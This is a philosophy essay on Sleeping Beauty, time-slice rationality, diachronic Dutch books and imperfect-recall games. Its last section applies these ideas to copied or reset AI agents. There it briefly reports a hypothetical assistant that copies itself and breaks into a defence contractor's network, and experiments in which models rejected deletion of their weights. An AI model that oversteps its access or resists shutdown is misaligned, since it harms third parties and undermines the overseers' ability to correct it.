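These are good objections to treating the two cases differently, but a thirder does not have to do so. Beauty could aim to minimize total inaccuracy across all the wakings she cannot tell apart, whoever they belong to. That goal is impartial and yields 1/3 in every version.

Builes has a more direct reason for preferring the average. A time-slicer should care about the accuracy of the present time-slice, and if you don't know which slice you are, your best estimate of that accuracy is an average over the slices you might be. Builes compares this with choosing selfishly between two societies without knowing who you will be. You would prefer a society of two people with a welfare of 25 each to a society of three people with 10, 20 and 30, although the second has the higher total.

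But the average has to be weighted by your credence in each centre, as Builes acknowledges in a footnote. With weights of 1/2 for the heads waking and 1/4 for each tails waking, the expected inaccuracy of the present slice is 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/4 × h² + 1/4 × h², which is lowest at h = 1/2. If Beauty thinks each of the three wakings equally likely to be her present one, it is 1/3 × (1 − h)² + 1/3 × h² + 1/3 × h², which is lowest at h = 1/3. Builes invokes a principle of Elga's that gives equal weight to indistinguishable centres within the same world. That principle settles how to divide the weight of tails between Monday and Tuesday, but not how much weight tails should have after Beauty wakes. Builes takes that weight from the chance of the coin, which assumes the halfer's answer, because a thirder denies that Beauty's credence should still match the chance after she wakes.

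### Recurring universes and the missing premise

Builes also argues from what thirding implies in other cases. In a case from Hannes Leitgeb, a chance event just after the Big Bang made our universe equally likely to expand for ever or to repeat its history endlessly. If extra centres make a hypothesis more probable, as they seem to when a thirder favours tails, you should be certain that history repeats. In Meacham's sceptical version, Many Brains, you give some credence to the hypothesis that someone is constantly making brains in vats with experiences just like yours. By the same reasoning, you would become certain that this is happening, and then that you are one of the brains. Darren Bradley's version concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a measurement with two possible outcomes leaves you with two successors. If you began with credence 1/2 in that interpretation,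 a single measurement would raise it to 2/3 whatever you saw, and ten would raise it above 0.999.

A thirder could try to avoid these consequences by pointing out that in these cases, unlike in Sleeping Beauty, the extra centres belong to different people. Builes replies that time-slicers can't appeal to this difference. They would have to find another relevant difference, accept the consequences, or give up thirding.

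Builes also tries to remove the main obstacle to double halfing, which is the assumption that Beauty's credence in heads must rise when she learns that it is Monday. Elga and Lewis both assumed this because the news eliminates a tails possibility. Elga argued that her credence should be 1/2 after the news, and so must have been lower before. Lewis argued that it should be 1/2 before the news, and so must be higher afterwards. A time-slicer can accept 1/2 at both times, because no fundamental norm connects them. The assumption is also hard to derive from Synchronic Conditionalization because, as Bostrom points out, Beauty's evidence changes without simply growing. Titelbaum's framework for lost certainties does yield a rise, but only with a principle that Titelbaum himself classifies as diachronic.

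However, the obstacle also has a synchronic form, which involves only Beauty's credences on Monday morning. If her credence in heads is 1/2 and she divides the rest equally between the two tails wakings, her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday is already 2/3. A double halfer has to explain why her credence in heads should not be 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

Expert Deference, Hedden's replacement for Reflection, makes this harder. It implies that if you are certain someone is an expert relative to you, your credence should equal the credence you expect them to have. Suppose the experimenters always tell Beauty the day in the evening. When she wakes, a double halfer gives credence 3/4 to Monday and 1/4 to Tuesday. Her evening credence in heads will be 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, so she expects it to be 3/8, but her present credence is 1/2. A thirder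 gives credence 2/3 to Monday, so she expects an evening credence of 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, which is the credence she already has. A double halfer might answer, with Bostrom, that the evening Beauty does not have strictly more evidence, since she has lost the evidence that nobody has told her the day. But everyone loses evidence of that sort as time passes, so by this standard our future selves would never be experts.

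Lewisian halfers have a similar problem on Sunday. They know that on Monday evening they will have credence 2/3 in heads whichever way the coin lands, and that they will then know what day it is, yet they keep a credence of 1/2. Thirders avoid this problem because, although their credence drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday morning, a Beauty who has lost track of the day is not an expert relative to her Sunday self.

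### Counterexamples to the Halfer Rule

To apply double halfing to other cases we need a general rule. The usual candidate is the Halfer Rule, which follows from minimizing expected average inaccuracy, as Rachael Briggs showed. Let Cr* be your rational prior, E your total evidence, and E* the strongest proposition entailed by E that is purely about what the world is like. Then, for any X that is also purely about the world:

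Cr(X) = Cr*(X | E*)

Beauty's evidence is compatible with both heads and tails at every stage, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Builes thinks the rule suits time-slicers because the rule and time-slice rationality both play down the importance of "I" in inquiry. But impartiality concerns whose attitudes you should take into account, so you could treat your own attitudes exactly like other people's and still count "today is Monday" as evidence about a coin.

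Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) describes a version with two fair coins. The experimenters wake Beauty on both days, with the usual memory loss in between. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the coins apart. Suppose she sees heads. Her credence that the two coins landed the same way should surely be 1/2, since seeing one fair coin's result gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it. But the Halfer Rule makes it 1/3. Her evidence rules out only the world where both coins landed tails, and the rule gives 1/3 to each of the other three, only one of which has matching coins. The rule also gives 1/3 for a match if she sees tails.

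If the experimenters then tell her that it is Monday, only two worlds are left, heads-heads and heads-tails, and the rule returns her credence to 1/2. She already knew that learning the day would have this effect, whichever day it was. She has not slept or lost any memories in the meantime, so it is hard to see why her credence should not have been 1/2 all along. Thirders get 1/2 throughout, because two of the four wakings at which Beauty sees heads are in the world where both coins landed heads.

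Time-slicers cannot dismiss this example by saying that it depends on a diachronic norm. The credence of 1/3 looks wrong at the moment Beauty has it, and it violates Expert Deference as well as Reflection. It also does not matter whose wakings they are, since the rule gives the same result if a duplicate wakes on Tuesday.

Conitzer considers how a halfer might respond. Beauty could treat her present waking as a random selection from all her wakings in the actual world. If both coins landed heads, she was certain to see heads, whereas if only one did, the probability was 1/2. So:

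P(both heads | sees heads) = (1 × 1/4) / (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2

That fixes the example, but it makes Beauty's credence on seeing heads depend on what would have happened on a tails day, although she can see that today's coin did not land tails. If the experimenters let her sleep through any day whose coin landed tails, every waking is a heads waking, and the same method gives 1/3. In cases described by John Pittard, the method also implies that two people with the same information should disagree. It doesn't help a double halfer either. In the original problem, all wakings after heads are on Monday but only half of those after tails are, so the method gives heads 2/3 when Beauty learns that it is Monday, which is Lewis's answer.

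An earlier counterexample of Titelbaum's adds a second fair coin to the original story, which the experimenters toss on Tuesday and which affects nothing. On waking, a double halfer who divides tails equally between the days gives credence 1/2 to its being Monday and the first coin landing heads, and 1/4 to its being Tuesday, when the second coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. Her credence that today's coin lands heads should therefore be 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 5/8, even though she knows the coin is fair.

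Builes accepts that this is a strong objection to anyone who became a double halfer to match the chances, but replies that time-slicers have a different motive. They want to keep epistemology impersonal, so a strange answer about "today's coin", a merely indexical matter, should not trouble them much. This reply does not work against Conitzer's example, in which the disputed proposition, that two coins match, is not indexical. It is also in tension with Builes's accuracy argument, which relies on the chances to weight heads and tails equally.

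### Does present evidence favour one third?

*Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) connects the two debates in the opposite way. Schwarz holds that Beauty's present evidence supports heads to degree 1/3, by the calculation with four equal centres, and that halfing makes sense only if earlier beliefs constrain later ones. Schwarz writes in a blog post that halfing is the most plausible answer if there are genuinely diachronic norms on belief, and that thirding follows if there are none. Hedden and Moss reject such norms, so they should be thirders.

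Schwarz does accept diachronic norms, and so is a halfer. Schwarz asks how Beauty, on Sunday, should plan to change her beliefs so that they are as accurate as possible later. If she considered only Monday, she should wake up certain that it is Monday, with credence 1/2 in heads. But if the coin lands tails, she will form the same beliefs again on Tuesday, when certainty that it is Monday would be badly wrong. Schwarz treats this as fission of a belief state, and averages the accuracy of the two later states. The Monday waking after heads then gets a weight of 1/2, and the Monday and Tuesday wakings after tails get 1/4 each. So Beauty should wake with credence 1/2 in heads and 3/4 in its being Monday. Learning that it is Monday should raise her credence in heads to 2/3.

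Even Schwarz's route to 1/2 leads to Lewisian halfing, not the double halfing that Builes recommends. Schwarz and Builes both use averages, but Schwarz can take the weights from Beauty's credences on Sunday, because on a diachronic view those credences still constrain what she should believe on Monday. Time-slicers can't get the weights this way. They might deny that ordinary Bayesian reasoning applies to self-locating propositions, as Schwarz takes Builes and Meacham to do, but Schwarz sees no good reason to. Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* likewise represents the problem within a standard Bayesian framework, and it defends the thirder answer.

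The weak point in the case for 1/3 is the centre at which Beauty is asleep. Joel Pust has objected to giving any probability to a situation in which she would be unconscious. Schwarz answers that she might be dreaming, and Arntzenius had already built an argument for 1/3 on that idea. In his example, Beauty has vivid dreams that she cannot immediately tell from waking life, and if the coin lands heads she will dream on Tuesday morning that she is waking up. Before she checks whether she is awake, she should give each of the four possibilities 1/4. Then she pinches herself and finds that she is awake, which rules out Tuesday after heads, so her credence in heads should fall to 1/3. Arntzenius thought that an ordinary Beauty, who never dreams, should have the same credence.

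That last step is open to doubt. Schwarz discusses a similar argument in which Beauty wakes on both days whatever the result, but soon gets a signal if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. Schwarz agrees that her credence in heads should be 1/3 when no signal comes. But in that story, unlike in the original, she knows on Sunday that her waking beliefs will occur twice however the coin lands. For Schwarz, this affects how she should plan to change her beliefs. It is less clear why this should matter to a time-slicer, who asks only what her evidence supports once no signal has come. A follower of the Halfer Rule would stay at 1/2 even after the pinch, although Beauty was certain to pass that test on tails and had only an even chance on heads.

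Counting the sleeper also supplies the impartial difference that Builes challenged thirders to find. In Schwarz's example, a teleporter will recreate Fred on one moon, and also on a second moon if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, there is no Fred on the second moon, even asleep, so his waking evidence rules nothing out and arguably supports heads to degree 1/2. Leitgeb's universes can be treated in the same way. The same proportion of centres have your evidence whether or not history repeats itself, so if each hypothesis divides its half of the prior equally among its centres, your credence stays at 1/2. Many Brains is harder, since the extra brains would increase the proportion of observers with your evidence. Relying on the sleeper is also somewhat arbitrary, because Beauty's credence in heads should apparently be 1/3 if she would sleep through Tuesday after heads, but 1/2 if she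 would die in the night.

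## What follows for agents that bet over time, are copied or have memories erased?

The best-known argument for conditionalization is the diachronic Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee you a loss, and in a diachronic Dutch book the bets come at different times. David Lewis and van Fraassen showed that people who violate conditionalization or Reflection will accept such bets, because each one looks fair when they take it.

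In Hedden's example, your credence in E is 0.5 and your credence in H given E is 0.75, but if you learn E, your credence in H will be 0.65. Before you learn whether E is true, a bookie pays you a cent to take Bets 1 and 2. If you then learn E, the bookie pays you another cent to take Bet 3.

| | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Bet 2 | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
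| Bet 3 | not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero by your credences at the time. The calculation is 0.5 × (0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75) for Bet 1 and 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 for Bet 3. The extra cent therefore makes each deal worth taking, yet you lose $5 whatever happens.

Hedden replies that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma between your earlier and later selves. In the original dilemma, each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if neither had. Here, if E is true, your earlier self values Bet 3 at 0.75 × (−35) + 0.25 × 65, or −$10, and would like your later self to refuse it. Your later self values Bets 1 and 2 together at −$5 and wishes your earlier self had refused them. Each self still prefers to take its own bets. Most people don't conclude that the prisoners are irrational,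 and Hedden thinks that assuming two selves of one person must be irrational begs the question against him.

Unlike the prisoners, who don't care about each other, your two selves want the same thing. Hedden answers that any concern you ought to have for your future self should already be part of your present preferences. The selves here lose money because they disagree about how to promote their shared interests. This seems right, since two business partners with a joint account and different opinions about H could lose $5 in the same way, and the loss alone would not show that either was irrational.

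But Hedden's other rules limit when this loss can occur. If you learn E and lose no evidence, Synchronic Conditionalization requires your new credence in H to be 0.75, and the bookie has nothing to exploit. So the victim has either lost evidence or violated Hedden's rule at one of the two times. Someone who rejects Uniqueness has to accept that two fully rational time-slices could produce the loss even when no evidence is lost.

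A defender of the argument might say that you ought to take the first two bets, ought to take the last one and ought not to take all three, and that you cannot meet all three demands. Hedden rejects the third demand because, in his view, "ought" applies to decisions made at a moment, and no momentary self can carry out the whole sequence.

It still seems foolish to pay a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. Doody explains this by our desire to tell flattering stories about ourselves. Suppose you put a $50 voucher in the box containing a beach holiday, then decide you would rather ski and take the other box. You look irrational, because you could have hidden your change of mind by taking the beach holiday. If instead a die roll decided which holiday went in which box, and the one you wanted was not in the box with your voucher, you do not look irrational, because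 neither choice could have hidden your bad luck. The desire to look good is a present one, so a time-slicer can recognize it as a reason. But it gives no reason for consistency to an agent that does not care how its history looks.

### Betting in Sleeping Beauty

Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, she can take a bet that loses her x if the coin landed heads and wins her 1 if it landed tails. She is offered it once after heads and twice after tails. Whether she should take it depends on her decision theory as well as her credences. A causal decision theorist considers only what her present act causes, so she counts one bet. An evidential decision theorist also considers what her act indicates about her other waking, when she presumably makes the same choice, so she counts two bets if the coin landed tails.

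| | Expected value of accepting | Accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made on Sunday | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2 | x < 2 |
| Causal thirder | 1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 1 | x < 2 |
| Evidential double halfer | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2 | x < 2 |
| Evidential thirder | 1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2 | x < 4 |
| Causal halfer | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 1 | x < 1 |

The evidential thirder in effect counts the second tails waking twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. At x = 3 she accepts the waking bet. If she has also bet 2.5 on heads at even odds on Sunday, she ends up with 2.5 − 3 if the coin lands heads and −2.5 + 2 if it lands tails, a loss of 0.5 either way. The causal halfer has the opposite problem. At x = 1.5 she would take the other side of the waking bet, and if she had bet 1.75 on tails on Sunday, she would lose 0.25 either way. A Lewisian halfer can be made to lose under both decision theories, because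 her credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. She could bet 1.5 on tails on Sunday and then, on Monday, take a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails, which would leave her down 0.5 either way.

The causal thirder and the evidential double halfer both do what Beauty would have planned on Sunday, although neither consults the plan. The thirder does so even though her credence in heads has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. So in this game, agents can follow the best plan without a norm requiring it, and a shift in credence between Sunday and Monday need not leave them worse off.

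Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a causal thirder always maximizes her expected total, as judged at the start, in "additive" games, where each choice adds its own amount to the payoff and affects nothing else. Evidential halfers have no such guarantee. In one of Conitzer's examples, retold here with coloured rooms, there are three equally likely outcomes: Beauty wakes once in a green room, once in a red room, or once in each. Pressing Left pays 3 if she wakes only once, and pressing Right pays 2 each time if she wakes twice. Always pressing Left is worth 2 on average, and always pressing Right only 4/3. But in a green room she thinks it equally likely that she wakes once or twice. If she also takes her choice as evidence of what she does in a red room, she values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1/2 × 4, or 2, so she presses Right. Conitzer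 (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, shows that this kind of reasoning can lead both halfers and thirders to a sure loss.

Conitzer does not think such results settle what Beauty should believe. A halfer can say that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs, whatever she would have wanted on Sunday. This reply suits time-slicers especially well.

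### Games of imperfect recall

Game theorists say that a player who forgets things has imperfect recall. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes one standard way to model such a player, as a team of separate agents who act independently on the player's behalf, and traces it to Harold Kuhn's work in 1953. This model comes close to Hedden's picture.

Such a team can do badly even when its members agree about everything. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes three times with no memory of the other wakings and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices are the same. Pressing Right now then raises her total from $200 to $300 if both are Left, and from nothing to $100 if both are Right.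 A causal reasoner therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when pressing Left every time would have earned her $200. Her three selves fail to coordinate, as three strangers in the same position might. Hedden's diagnosis of conflicting opinions does not apply, because they have the same aims, evidence and credences.

If Beauty may randomize, her best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15 each time, which is worth about $221. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study when separate choices add up to the best plan. They pair causal decision theory with thirding and evidential decision theory with double halfing. For each pair they define an equilibrium as a strategy you have no reason to abandon at any point, assuming you otherwise follow it. Building on earlier work by Oesterheld and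 Conitzer, they show that the best plan is always an equilibrium of both kinds, and that every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one.

The converse fails, even for evidential reasoners. In one of their games, you first choose L or R (or a third option that earns nothing). If you choose L, you face the same choice again without remembering the first. Later you choose X or Y, without knowing how often you have chosen before. You get 5 for L, then R, then X, and 1 for an immediate R followed by Y. If l, r and x are your probabilities of choosing L, R and X, your expected payoff is:

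U = 5 × l × r × x + r × (1 − x)

The best plan is to toss a coin between L and R and then choose X, which is worth 5/4. But always choosing R and then Y, which is worth 1, is also an equilibrium. If you always choose R at the first stage, X earns nothing, and if you always choose Y at the second, choosing L has no benefit. You can do better only by changing your behaviour at both stages, which no single decision does.

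Finding the best plan is also NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. Causal equilibria are easier to look for, because they correspond to points where small changes to the strategy bring no first-order gain, and a computer can search for these by gradual improvement. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to games with several players.

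For a time-slicer, a plan can be useful without being binding. If you remember settling on the best plan, you have evidence that your other selves are following it, and given that evidence it is best for you to follow it too. By the same reasoning, if you remember settling on a worse equilibrium, it is best for you to stick with that.

### Should you follow a plan you would no longer choose?

According to updateless decision theory, you should carry out the policy that looked best before you had your evidence, even if that evidence now makes it look bad. Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against this in a blog post.

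The main example is a transparent version of Newcomb's problem. You face two see-through boxes, a small one containing $1,000 and a large one. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the large box only if they expected you to leave the small one on seeing the million. You see the million. The best policy beforehand was to take only the large box, since people with that policy find it full. But taking both boxes now gets you $1,000 more.

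DiGiovanni treats your earlier and later selves as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. If your earlier self can bind your later self to take one box, it should, and this requires no updateless theory. But merely intending to take one box doesn't oblige your later self to do so, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. Ordinary resolutions often work because they change what your later self wants. Once you have set out for the gym, it is easier to carry on than to go home, and your conscience may stop you betraying a friend's secret. DiGiovanni doubts that resolving to take one box would have a similar effect on someone looking at both boxes.

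An updateless theorist can reply that your later self is choosing a policy, not an isolated act, and that taking one box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni objects that this policy makes the most money only from the standpoint of someone unsure what the box contains, and your later self is sure. The objection is correct, but the dispute is over which standpoint counts, so neither side can assume its own answer as a premise.

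The better updateless reply comes from Joe Carlsmith's discussion of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue you from the desert only if they predict that you will pay once you reach the city. In the desert, you would gladly set up a bomb that would blow off your arm if you failed to pay. Carlsmith asks why you shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why your mother, who wants you to live, doesn't burn $5 when a harmless driver demands it after you are already safe. The comparison shows that your later self gains nothing by paying, but it doesn't help you in the desert, where you may die because the driver can foresee this reasoning.

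DiGiovanni grants that it could therefore be sensible to convince yourself of updatelessness in advance. Time-slice rationality is a standard for judging decisions, and you might do better by that standard if you did not believe in it. But this defence applies only if an earlier self existed who could benefit, and some people use updatelessness to settle anthropic questions in which no such self existed.

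DiGiovanni's argument also requires you to be certain that the money is really there. If the predictor works by simulating you, you might be the simulation, and your choice might determine whether the real box gets the million. A causal decision theorist who cared about the real person's winnings could then take one box for reasons based only on present evidence.

Most plans are incomplete, which raises a more ordinary difficulty. You might decide in January to visit Lisbon in the spring and leave the flights and hotel for later. In *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), Snedegar argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one diachronic norm for reasoning, which is to fill in the details of such plans. The article also explores a synchronic alternative. In *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman* (2017), Hedden defends his theory against this and other objections.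 His general approach suggests that you should work out the details whenever your present beliefs and desires make doing so worth the effort. That explains why you should book the flights before prices rise. It is less clear what is wrong with someone who sensibly judges every day that tomorrow will do just as well, and so never makes the trip.

### Software agents that are copied or reset

Duplication and erased memories are mostly thought experiments for people, but they are routine for software. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI driving assistant might have to judge how well someone drives without being allowed to store information about them. The same program may also run in many places at once, or in a simulation that tests whether it can be trusted, and each instance lacks the information available to the others.

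*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2002) argues that if Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him, he should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. If the duplicate will suffer unless the duplicate surrenders, Dr. Evil therefore has a selfish reason to surrender. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) objects that requiring equal confidence treats uncertainty as if it were a known risk and leads to incoherence in some paradoxical cases. With infinitely many duplicates, for instance, you cannot give each possibility the same positive credence without exceeding a total of 1.

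Elga's conclusion fits Hedden's view. The original and the duplicate have the same evidence, so if Uniqueness is true, they should have the same credences, whichever of them is the "real" Dr. Evil. The same would apply to a software agent that knew it was one of eighteen instances in indistinguishable states. By Elga's principle, it should give credence 1/18 to being the original. Once the instances receive different instructions, their evidence differs and their credences may too.

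The Sleeping Beauty bets also apply to copied agents if a coin toss decides whether one instance or two will run. But the evidential double halfer accepts bets up to x = 2 only if the two instances care about their joint winnings. If each cares only about its own, the evidential calculation becomes 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 1, and the limit falls to 1. So whether copies can follow their designer's best plan depends on their aims as well as their reasoning.

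A reset raises the question of whether an agent should follow plans it no longer remembers making. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) considers whether restarting a chat session creates a new agent, and whether two processes that share a copied memory are both the original. It defines the agent as a lasting record of identity, memory and executable code, while the language model that runs it can change. This definition could be a sensible way to decide which program may use an account or finish a job, but on Hedden's view it would not determine what the program should believe or do. A restored instance that finds a plan in its logs should treat it like a plan from a well-informed colleague. If the earlier instance rationally assessed evidence that the reset erased, Expert Deference favours relying on its judgment. If the restored instance knows more, it may drop the plan, unless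 others are relying on the plan or changing course would be too disruptive.

It also matters what counts as part of an agent's present state. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can recall each fact about its identity and commitments when tested, yet never have them all active together when it acts. Under Hedden's rule, what the agent should do depends on whether a commitment it could look up but has not looked up counts as present evidence, and Hedden leaves open what evidence is.

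Developers can shape what a model takes itself to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained some models to identify with their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and others to identify with their weights together with their tools, access and memory. The second group rejected the deletion of their weights in 19 to 70 per cent of responses. In four cases out of five, they did so less often than models that identified with their weights alone. Hedden's argument from personal identity applies here. If training can change an agent's idea of who it is this easily, it would be strange for that idea to determine what the agent should believe about, say, tomorrow's weather.

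But Hedden's rules still require us to know where one agent stops and another begins at a single time, because it is irrational for one agent to believe both P and not-P, but not for two agents to disagree. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden (2019) rejects several criteria for what makes one agent at a time. He concludes that there are vastly more agents than we usually suppose, much as some metaphysicians think any collection of objects makes up a further object. Which of these agents we should pay attention to depends on our purposes in calling things rational or irrational.

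*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses the same problem in law. In its example, an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a user's home internet, gets help from other companies' models, and ends up breaking into a defence contractor's network. The question is whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. The paper argues for units with stable, coherent goals, because a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever made the decision. It proposes "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AIs would run. The AIs controlling a corporation's money and computing power would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Hedden could accept such units for legal purposes, since a momentary agent can be deterred by a future loss if it now cares about the resources at stake.

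Pluralism is harder to combine with Hedden's theory of belief. Synchronic Conditionalization applies to an agent's total evidence, and one copy doesn't have the same evidence as all eighteen together. If both the copy and the group are agents, each should have the credences its own evidence supports, and these may conflict. Someone deciding what the copy should do next still has to choose whose credences to use. Hedden argued from fission that you can work out what people should believe without first settling who they are. But when copies share some of their memory, you may first have to settle who the agent is at that moment.
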